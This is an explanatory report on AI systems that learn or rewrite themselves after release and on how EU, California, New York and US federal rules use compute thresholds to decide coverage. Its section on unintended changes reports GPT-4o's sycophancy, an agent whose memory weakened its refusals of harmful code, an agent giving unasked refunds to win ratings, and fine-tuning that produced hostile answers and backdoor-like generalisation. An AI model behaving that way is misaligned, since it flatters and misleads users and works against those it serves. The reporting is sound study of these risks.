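GPT-4 first lists the important people, places and ideas in a document, then takes them in pairs and threes and writes about how the document relates them. A textbook on linear algebra might yield "vector" and "linear space", and a paragraph explaining that a vector is an element of a linear space. The process produced 455 million tokens. Yang trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, for two passes over this text, mixed with general web text to limit forgetting.

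Yang then asked the model 4,609 multiple-choice questions without letting it consult the documents. Accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, compared with 51.30% for GPT-4 under the same conditions. Repeatedly paraphrasing the documents helped much less.

Yang uses a simplified model to explain how rewriting a text could teach a network more than the text itself. The model treats knowledge as a table of related pairs. A document may link A with B in one place and B with C in another. A network that only memorises will store those two links and miss the one between A and C. Writing about A and C together means deriving the missing link from the other two and stating it, so the network can memorise it. The simplified model predicts that accuracy will rise quickly, then more slowly, and finally level off. The first two stages roughly match what Yang observed.

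GPT-4 is far more capable than the model it was teaching, so the gain might have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. Yang tested this by having a model of about the student's size write the text instead. The student's accuracy was lower at each quantity of text but kept rising at a similar rate, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the variety of the material. The text also contained some errors. In a sample of 150 sentences, about half were matters of opinion, and the source supported 94% of the rest. An error rate of about 6% may be tolerable for questions about short stories but would be worrying in a medical system that wrote such mistakes into its weights.

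Search still worked slightly better than retraining alone, which gave about 80% of the same benefit. The original model scored 60.35% when it could search the documents, and the retrained model scored 62.60% with the same search tool. People chose the documents, the prompts, the amount of old text to replay and the length of training, and all of this took place in a laboratory before anyone used the retrained model.

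### Models that write their own training material

Zweiger and colleagues gave the model more of this work. Their method, SEAL, trains a model to write "self-edits", which are instructions and examples for its own further training. It uses one loop inside another:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each candidate.
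3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software picks the candidate that produced the best score and trains the original model to write more like it.

Steps 2 and 3 form the inner loop, in which a model learns a passage. The outer loop teaches it how to prepare passages for learning. Zweiger and colleagues compare this to a student who learns to take better notes. After two rounds of the outer loop, each using 50 passages, they obtained these results with a model of 7 billion weights:

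| Training material | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's own statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned to write better study material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote for it, although the lead on single passages was under one percentage point. SEAL also did well on visual puzzles, where self-edits specified how to vary the examples and how fast to train. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% without the outer loop and 100% with settings people designed. But the test contained only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the small model could solve them with the right settings.

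When a model using SEAL learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The method is also slow, since testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and it requires a set of questions and answers for every passage. A model reading its users' documents would not have these. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, but it would then be tested on questions it wrote itself.

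*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out another restriction in SEAL, whose self-edits supply only training data and settings for a fixed procedure to apply. In principle, a self-edit could be any program that changes the system, including one that collects new data or rebuilds the surrounding software. By Yang's definition, SEAL partly generates its own training signal but does not choose its own learning algorithm.

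### Memory that changes at several speeds

Google researchers have tried to change the network so that it can learn new material without losing the old. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) attribute the inability of today's language models to retain new information to the speeds at which their parts change. In a standard model, one component responds afresh to every token in the conversation, the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training, and no part changes at a speed in between.

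Their proposal fills this gap with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. A fast block might change its weights after every 512 tokens and a slower one after several thousand. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget. A slower block may still hold what new material has overwritten in a fast one, and the connections between them can restore part of it. Only a small share of the weights changes at any moment, which limits the computation needed. A model called Hope combines these blocks with a component that generates some of its own learning targets and adjusts how strongly it responds to new input.

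In the most relevant test, models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material supplied during use. An ordinary model did reasonably well with either language alone, but much worse when it had to learn one after the other. A version with three extra levels of memory learned them in sequence almost as well as the ordinary model learned each alone. Behrouz and colleagues also report that the design beat several rival methods at sorting text into a growing number of categories, such as 77 kinds of request to a bank.

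The design is weak at exact recall. Behrouz and colleagues hid several labelled items in about 16,000 tokens of text and asked for one of them. The full Hope model succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a comparable standard model. A hybrid that kept the standard model's attention mechanism scored 60.8%, so developers could probably add the new memory without giving up recall. The blog post *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) gives the aim as reducing catastrophic forgetting or even avoiding it completely. The experiments support only the first aim, and they cover two languages and a few sets of categories, far less than a year of work with thousands of users. People also fixed the number of memory levels and the speed at which each updates.

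### Agents that rewrite their own code

Other researchers leave the model frozen and let the agent revise its own harness. The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a complicated system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

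The system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, it selects an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent studies the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. It keeps weaker versions because a change that lowers the score may make a better one possible later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

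After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20% at the start. It had given itself more precise editing tools, and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The improvements also carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the earlier version used in the search. With the newer model, the original agent solved 19% of problems and the improved one solved 59.5%.

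On a second test, Polyglot, the size of the improvement depended on which problems were counted. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems used to select agents during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The improvement was real, but about a third of the gain measured on the 50 problems did not appear on the full test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the fact that fixing software and improving a coding agent take much the same skill. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at rewriting itself as a result. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the system can therefore also revise the part of its program that proposes improvements, which is the "improver" in the notation introduced earlier for recursive self-improvement.

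Over 100 rounds, these agents learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers and to design the rewards used to train a simulated robot. Their median score on paper review rose from zero to 0.710, but part of that gain came from learning to submit answers in the right format, which the first agent had failed to do. The robotics score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 achieved with a standard reward.

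The strongest evidence that the agents had become better at improving comes from a transfer experiment. The researchers froze the improvement procedures developed during these two tasks and applied them to a new one, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the transferred procedures produced agents that scored 0.630, while the original procedure produced agents that scored zero. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave almost all the benefit, while transferring only the part that performs tasks gave little. Among other things, the agents had built a system for tracking performance and a memory for lessons. In one note, an agent recorded that a revision had gone too far and made it accept 94% of papers, and the next version corrected this.

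The advantage shrank with time. After 200 rounds in which the procedures could keep changing, agents with the inherited procedure reached 0.640 and agents starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The inherited procedure seems to have helped agents improve sooner more than it raised the level they could eventually reach. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, people fixed the underlying model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing which agents to develop further.

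These searches ran in closed test environments, and one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. A related system, Live-SWE-Agent, comes closer to change after release. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it revises its own tools while working on a software problem. A customer using such an agent could rely on a tool that did not exist when the developer tested the product.

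### Retraining several times a day

Cursor bases its frequent updates to the Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on what users do. The company explained the method in a September 2025 blog post, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The model can show a suggestion or stay silent. In the post's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If p is the probability that the user will accept, the expected reward for a suggestion is

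0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Under the rewards, the model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so nobody has to write that rule into it. Cursor releases a version, collects users' responses, trains on them and releases the next version. The company said that releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours. It reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

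Cursor still decides what to reward and when to release each version. The method works because the task is narrow and every suggestion gets a quick, clear response. A general-purpose assistant that gives advice about a divorce may never get feedback showing whether the advice was good.

As far as the public record shows, the leading general-purpose models still do not update their weights while people use them, as Wilf-Townsend observed almost a year ago. The agents in the November 2026 version of *Hyperagents*, for instance, are still built on frozen models. But new versions and added memory are enough to cause large and unexpected changes in behaviour.

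### Changes in behaviour that nobody intended

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was supposed to become more engaging by talking to people. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. The company said it had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the weakness that a coordinated group exploited. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour Tay had learned. Either way, the public used Tay differently from Microsoft's test users.

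In later cases, behaviour shifted without hostile users. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same name. They asked each version whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy appeared to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

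The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime. When they tried other numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", whatever the number. Neither version could tell the two apart, and the update had mainly changed which answer the model usually gave. The same study had found a steep drop in the share of GPT-4's code that would run as supplied. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version had started to add formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study had not shown a loss of capability.

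Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The criticism is a sound warning about how to measure change, but a change in behaviour alone can still do harm. A company's software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have stopped working, even if the code was as good as before.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 had more serious effects. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, praising poor ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

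In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made the problem worse.

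Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions. The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it relied on whether people liked the answers, the same signal that had caused the problem.

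In that case a company had at least decided to change the model, but agents can also change through their own experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues call harmful changes of this kind "misevolution". They studied agents that updated their weights, memory, tools or working procedures. In one experiment, a coding agent built up a memory of its earlier work while its model stayed frozen. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% before it had this memory to 54.4% afterwards. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as a reference reversed part of the drop.

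This can happen without an attacker. In one customer-service example, an agent records that customers give high ratings when they receive refunds. It then starts to offer refunds to people who have not asked for them, because its memory contains the ratings but not the cost to the company. These experiments show that a record of successful work can weaken a safeguard with no obvious connection to that work. Because they were designed to find failures, they do not show how common such failures are among agents in ordinary use.

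New training material can have similarly wide effects. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples that contained hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, including statements that AI should enslave humans, to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave none.

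Even harmless training material can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject it covers. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model trained to use the bird names from a nineteenth-century book. It began to answer other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a recent invention. The model had apparently inferred a whole setting in which the outdated names would be normal.

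These findings show a gap in research on continual learning. Yang measured whether a model had absorbed a set of books, and Zweiger and colleagues measured whether it remembered earlier passages. Neither test would show whether the model had become more willing to help with a crime. A method could solve catastrophic forgetting, as researchers usually measure it, and still let the model's behaviour drift.

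### What a single test before release can miss

A test before release can fail because the system changes afterwards, or because the test never measured what mattered. In the first case, exemplified by the coding agent studied by Shao and colleagues, a test of the agent's refusals would have been accurate on the first day but badly wrong once the agent had gained some experience. GPT-4o is an example of the second, since OpenAI tested the version it was about to release. Repeating the same tests every week would help with the agent but would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which became known because a very large number of people used the model and complained.

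Frequent updates make repeated testing harder. If a company updated a model three times a day, the results of a week-long evaluation would apply to a version 21 updates old. The company could run a short automatic test on every version and a longer one occasionally, but the short test would cover only problems that somebody had already thought of. The model might also end up being optimised to pass the short test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a system that improves itself against that benchmark may become less safe with each generation.

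A system that changes often can still keep good records. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working version of its agent, along with each version's score and parent, so an investigator could find the revision that introduced a fault and return to the version before it. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4 users could see that its answers had changed, but OpenAI had not published what it had altered, so outside researchers had to work that out by testing the model with questions about prime numbers.

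## How laws decide which systems they cover when capability can grow

A duty to test a system or keep records about it applies only if the law covers that system. Legislators usually decide coverage using facts available around the time of release, which works better for a model that stays fixed than for one that keeps gaining skills. They have used two main criteria, the kind of system and the amount of computation used to train it.

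### Why an AI system need not learn to count as one

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital, an explanatory note that precedes the Act's articles, describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that allows a system to change while in use. Under the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the EU followed closely, AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

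Under the EU AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explained that "may" makes self-learning optional. A credit-scoring model with fixed weights and one that adjusts itself every night are therefore both AI systems if they meet the rest of the definition.

If the Act had required adaptiveness, most AI products now on sale would fall outside it, and a company could escape regulation by freezing its model. The drawback of making adaptiveness optional is that the definition treats systems that learn after release the same as those that don't. The Act addresses that difference elsewhere, mainly through its rules on substantial modification of high-risk systems.

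The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model, which must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to the definitions of AGI based only on what a system can do. GPT-5 easily meets the Act's definition, even though Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a zero for long-term memory storage.

### Superintelligence in two American bills

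The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes self-improvement in its definition of "artificial superintelligence". The term covers AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them. The AI can work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives. It can match or exceed human performance in most domains, including learning. And it can "potentially" change or improve its own functions by itself, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

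The last characteristic combines self-improvement with loss of control, so a system that improved itself under dependable supervision might not have it. But the words "potentially" and "plausibly" make it easy to satisfy. A coding agent that rewrites its own tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did in the laboratory, could arguably have this characteristic even if its abilities were far too narrow to qualify.

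The bill's definition of superintelligence has little practical effect, because developers' duties depend on how much computation they use in training. Developers with a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a federal testing programme and supply code, training data and weights on request. They could not release the system without taking part, and the fine for a breach would be at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence matters only for the Department of Energy's studies. The department would help Congress judge whether the systems it tested might reach superintelligence, and would prepare options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

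A company would therefore never have to decide whether its system could improve itself, which is probably wise when experts disagree about how to tell. But the programme would not cover a self-improving system below the computing threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different threshold or another test, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. As of June 2026, Legisletter's page on the bill, *S. 2938*, showed no action since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

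Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar leave self-improvement out of their proposal. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition matters a great deal because people who tried to get round the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. "A broad range" is a lower standard than "most domains" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A system that matches a well-educated adult, which Hendrycks and colleagues would call an AGI, could already be banned as a superintelligence.

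Both proposals extend to systems that someone could "easily" modify to meet the definition. This is the most useful part of the wording for a changing system, because it concerns what the system could become. The wording is also vague, so a court might have to decide whether a month of learning from customers counts as modification, and whether it was easy. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms for advanced AI, points out that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from specialists' usage.

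### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on a private definition of AGI. Microsoft had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' announcements and press reports.

When its partnership with Microsoft began in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defined AGI by performance at economically valuable work, a standard that is hard to apply in a contract. The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies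 announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

OpenAI and Microsoft removed the condition on 27 April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

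None of the published or reported versions required a system to learn after release or improve itself. The profit test depended on earnings, so a frozen model could have qualified as an AGI if it sold well enough, and learning continually would not have qualified a system that earned nothing. Although the test had almost nothing to do with intelligence, it made sense for investors who wanted to know when their entitlement ended.

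Five months after the change, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived. Under the old terms, a formal declaration of this would have gone to the panel. Fixed dates avoid disputes over whether AGI has arrived, but they don't help a legislature that wants to restrict a dangerous system, because such a system may appear earlier or later than the date set.

### Why a ban defined by outcome comes too late

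Some campaigners want an international ban on AGI, which they define as any AI development that could lead to human extinction. A forum post by a lawyer, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, argues that such a ban could not work as law because a ban has to take effect before the harm occurs. If a system can be identified as forbidden only by its final result, nobody can prove a breach until that result has occurred, and no court would exist to hear the case after an extinction.

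A campaigner could correctly reply that "could lead to" refers to a risk, which exists before any harm does, but a prosecutor would have to prove that risk. Unless the law specified which features made a system dangerous, the two sides would call experts who disagreed with each other, and the company would carry on in the meantime.

The lawyer would instead forbid the conditions that make catastrophe possible, as other laws already do. European data-protection authorities can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has intentionally breached it, and American export controls penalise unlicensed supply regardless of intent. The post's main model is nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the equivalent might be an ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale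 or deceive people systematically, though the lawyer offers these only as illustrations.

Lawyers want precise thresholds because companies will exploit vague ones, just as multinationals legally avoid tax. But such thresholds are easier to apply to plutonium than to AI. Eight kilograms of plutonium in a vault will still be about eight kilograms next year, whereas an AI system that cannot copy itself to another computer in March might be able to by September, after an update or after building better tools. A law based on capabilities would have to specify who repeats the measurement and how often.

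The lawyer predicts that if nobody does this work, policymakers will fall back on the amount of computation used in training, because it is the easiest thing to measure. Legislators in Europe and the United States have largely used that measure.

### Counting computation under the EU AI Act

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a simple estimate for large language models of a common type:

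C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The compute figure combines the model's size with the amount of its training data, and a developer can work it out before training starts. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, but considers it the most suitable one available.

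The EU uses two thresholds. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, usually counts as a general-purpose AI model. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold may qualify.

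The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than presumed, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission may also give a model below the threshold the same classification if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

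These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rest of the Act takes full effect in 2028.

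### When a modified model becomes a new one

For the Commission, whether a change produces a new model with a new provider depends mainly on who makes the change.

Under the European Commission's final guidelines, a model modified by its original provider remains the same model for its whole life, beginning with the large pre-training run. In April 2025, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed that a provider's own modifications should create a distinct model if they used more than a third of the compute threshold that brought the original under the relevant rules. For the systemic-risk rules, that meant roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The final guidelines dropped this proposal. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, confirms that the compute test for new models now applies only to downstream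 actors, the companies that modify someone else's model.

A provider could therefore retrain a model on its users' conversations every night for years without legally creating a new model. The provider must still keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, which suits a learning model better than a one-time conformity assessment. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Awkwardly, even heavy retraining in 2026 does not bring that deadline forward, because the deadline covers the model's whole life.

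A downstream company becomes the provider of a modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A company that exceeds that threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for its own modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

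It may be unclear who has modified a model that learns from its users. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If CodeBot, the coding assistant in the Oxford example, learns on its developer's servers, the developer is probably the one modifying it. A bank that downloads the weights and runs the learning on its own computers would probably be the modifier instead.

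### Fifty-five years of learning

Suppose the bank starts with the model in the earlier calculation, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and lets it learn from staff every day using 10²¹ FLOP. Using the Commission's assumptions about the Nvidia H100 chip, that is about two dozen chips running around the clock. By the formula above, it would be enough to train the model on some 330 million tokens a day, around 250 times the library in Yang's experiment. The one-third line is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the bank would reach it after

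(2 × 10²⁵) / 10²¹ = 20,000 days, or about 55 years

Until then, the indicative test would not make the bank a provider, however much the model had changed.

If the bank does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the bank would reach in roughly nine years. A company that knows less about its model therefore becomes responsible for it much sooner, which is hard to justify except as a way of having some number to use.

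Both calculations also assume that the compute used each day is added together. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and contain no rule for combining a series of them. If each night's learning is a separate modification, the bank will never reach the threshold. It is also unclear what happens if one company modifies a model using 20% of its original compute and a second company adds another 20%. The Commission could still find that the accumulated changes were significant, since it promises to assess each case individually. But a company looking for a practical answer would find a threshold far above the compute it was likely to use.

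The consultation draft had addressed one kind of accumulation. A company that modified a model below the systemic-risk threshold would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original compute plus the modification exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, if one company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another added 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would have given the second company those duties. Under the final guidelines, the second company is presumably not a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer never crossed the threshold. Nobody would have to assess the systemic risks unless the Commission stepped in.

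It is also debatable whether the compute a provider uses for a model's learning while it is in use counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to track compute throughout a model's life and, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to its capabilities. But a recital of the Act describes the total as computation intended to enhance capabilities "prior to deployment". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

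A more basic weakness of the one-third rule is that compute is evidently a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The Commission may well be right that a modification using a third of the original compute will usually change a model significantly, but smaller modifications may do so too. By the same formula, Yang's retraining of Llama 3 8B took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Meta had trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold is about five thousand times higher, yet the retraining clearly improved the model's answers about the documents. Betley and colleagues likewise changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects with a small set of programming examples. Neither experiment shows that a model had acquired a dangerous new capability.

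The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for when modifying a model makes a company a provider. Its *General FAQ* says this should happen only in exceptional circumstances, so that most companies can build on existing models without excessive burdens. A rule that covered every small adjustment would require paperwork for thousands of harmless products. The Commission expects more modifications to meet the threshold as companies use more compute for them, and has said it may change its approach.

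### California and New York

Two American states use a higher threshold. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both laws count the compute from the original training run together with compute from any later training or fine-tuning of an existing foundation model.

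The model in the example, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is therefore above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but outside both state laws. If its developer used another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the state laws would apply. Adding the stages prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its training. It makes little difference for a model that learns slowly in use, because at 10²¹ FLOP a day the model would take about 110 years to reach the state threshold.

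When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she said that the bill lacked specificity and that she had agreed on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed substantial amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which might let it respond to new kinds of learning faster than the legislature could.

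The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the heavier duties now fall on "large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million, whereas the earlier version used a compute-based test. The maximum civil penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a foundation model must be "adaptable" to a range of tasks. A frozen model can meet this requirement because it concerns what the model can be made to do.

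| Law or bill | Main threshold | Treatment of later training | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, indicative | Provider's changes remain the same model; others may become providers above one third | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Counts towards the total, though learning in use is arguable | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Counts towards the total | In force |
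| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Counts towards the total | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ operations | Not specified | In committee when last checked in June 2026 |

Thresholds of this kind can become outdated even if models don't change after release. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal category that stops matching its purpose. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a high-performance computer by the number of operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. The EU has already changed its lower threshold once. The AI Office proposed 10²² FLOP in April 2025, and the Commission raised it tenfold by July after deciding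 that some of the models used to set the first figure were unrepresentative research projects.

### When capability grows after the count

Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use would make these problems much worse. Thresholds based on training compute rest on the assumption that a model's abilities are fixed and that the compute used to train it indicates what they are. If a model keeps learning from its users, training compute becomes a less informative measure over time. A pharmaceutical company might inadvertently teach its copy something dangerous about biology, and a user might wear down the safeguards on another copy. There could eventually be at least as many different models as users, which Wilf-Townsend suggests might end model-based regulation altogether.

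The argument is strongest for models below a threshold. Learning only adds to a model's compute, so a model already above 10²⁵ FLOP stays above it whatever its users teach it. For those models, the threshold still usefully identifies the developers that a regulator should watch. The danger is that a model outside the rules could become as capable as the models they cover without anyone noticing.

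The same difficulty arises when a model's weights stay fixed but the software around it improves. The Darwin Gödel Machine became much better at fixing software without any change to its model's weights. A total of training compute would not reflect that improvement, because none of the extra computation went into training the model. Wilf-Townsend's concern about out-of-date thresholds therefore applies even if laboratories do not solve continual learning.

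European law partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model because of its capabilities or impact. But the Commission first has to learn that the model has changed, which is feasible for a popular chatbot on one company's servers and much harder for ten thousand private copies. A capability threshold, like the one the lawyer proposed for a ban, would face the same difficulty, because somebody would have to find and test the copies.

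### Regulating the company instead

Other commentators would place duties on AI developers as organisations and pay less attention to individual models. A regulator would look at how a company manages risk, whom it employs to test its systems and how it responds to warnings. This approach is attractive for systems that change after release because a company's duty to run a competent safety programme continues when it updates a model, and nobody has to decide whether the updated version is legally the same as the previous one.

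California and New York regulate partly by company. Both use revenue to decide which developers owe the heaviest duties, and California's law covers some risks from models that a company uses only internally. But in both states, revenue matters only if the developer has trained a model with enough compute. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose only model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would not be a frontier developer, even if that model had learned a great deal since its release. To gain the advantages of regulating companies, a legislature would have to cover them based on their size or activities, regardless of any model's compute.

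Revenue thresholds can also lag behind capability because both laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. A small company whose system improved dramatically in February could remain outside the heavier duties until the following January, or longer if it chose not to sell the system. A test based on research spending would cover some of these companies earlier, but not a group that cheaply improved a capable open model.

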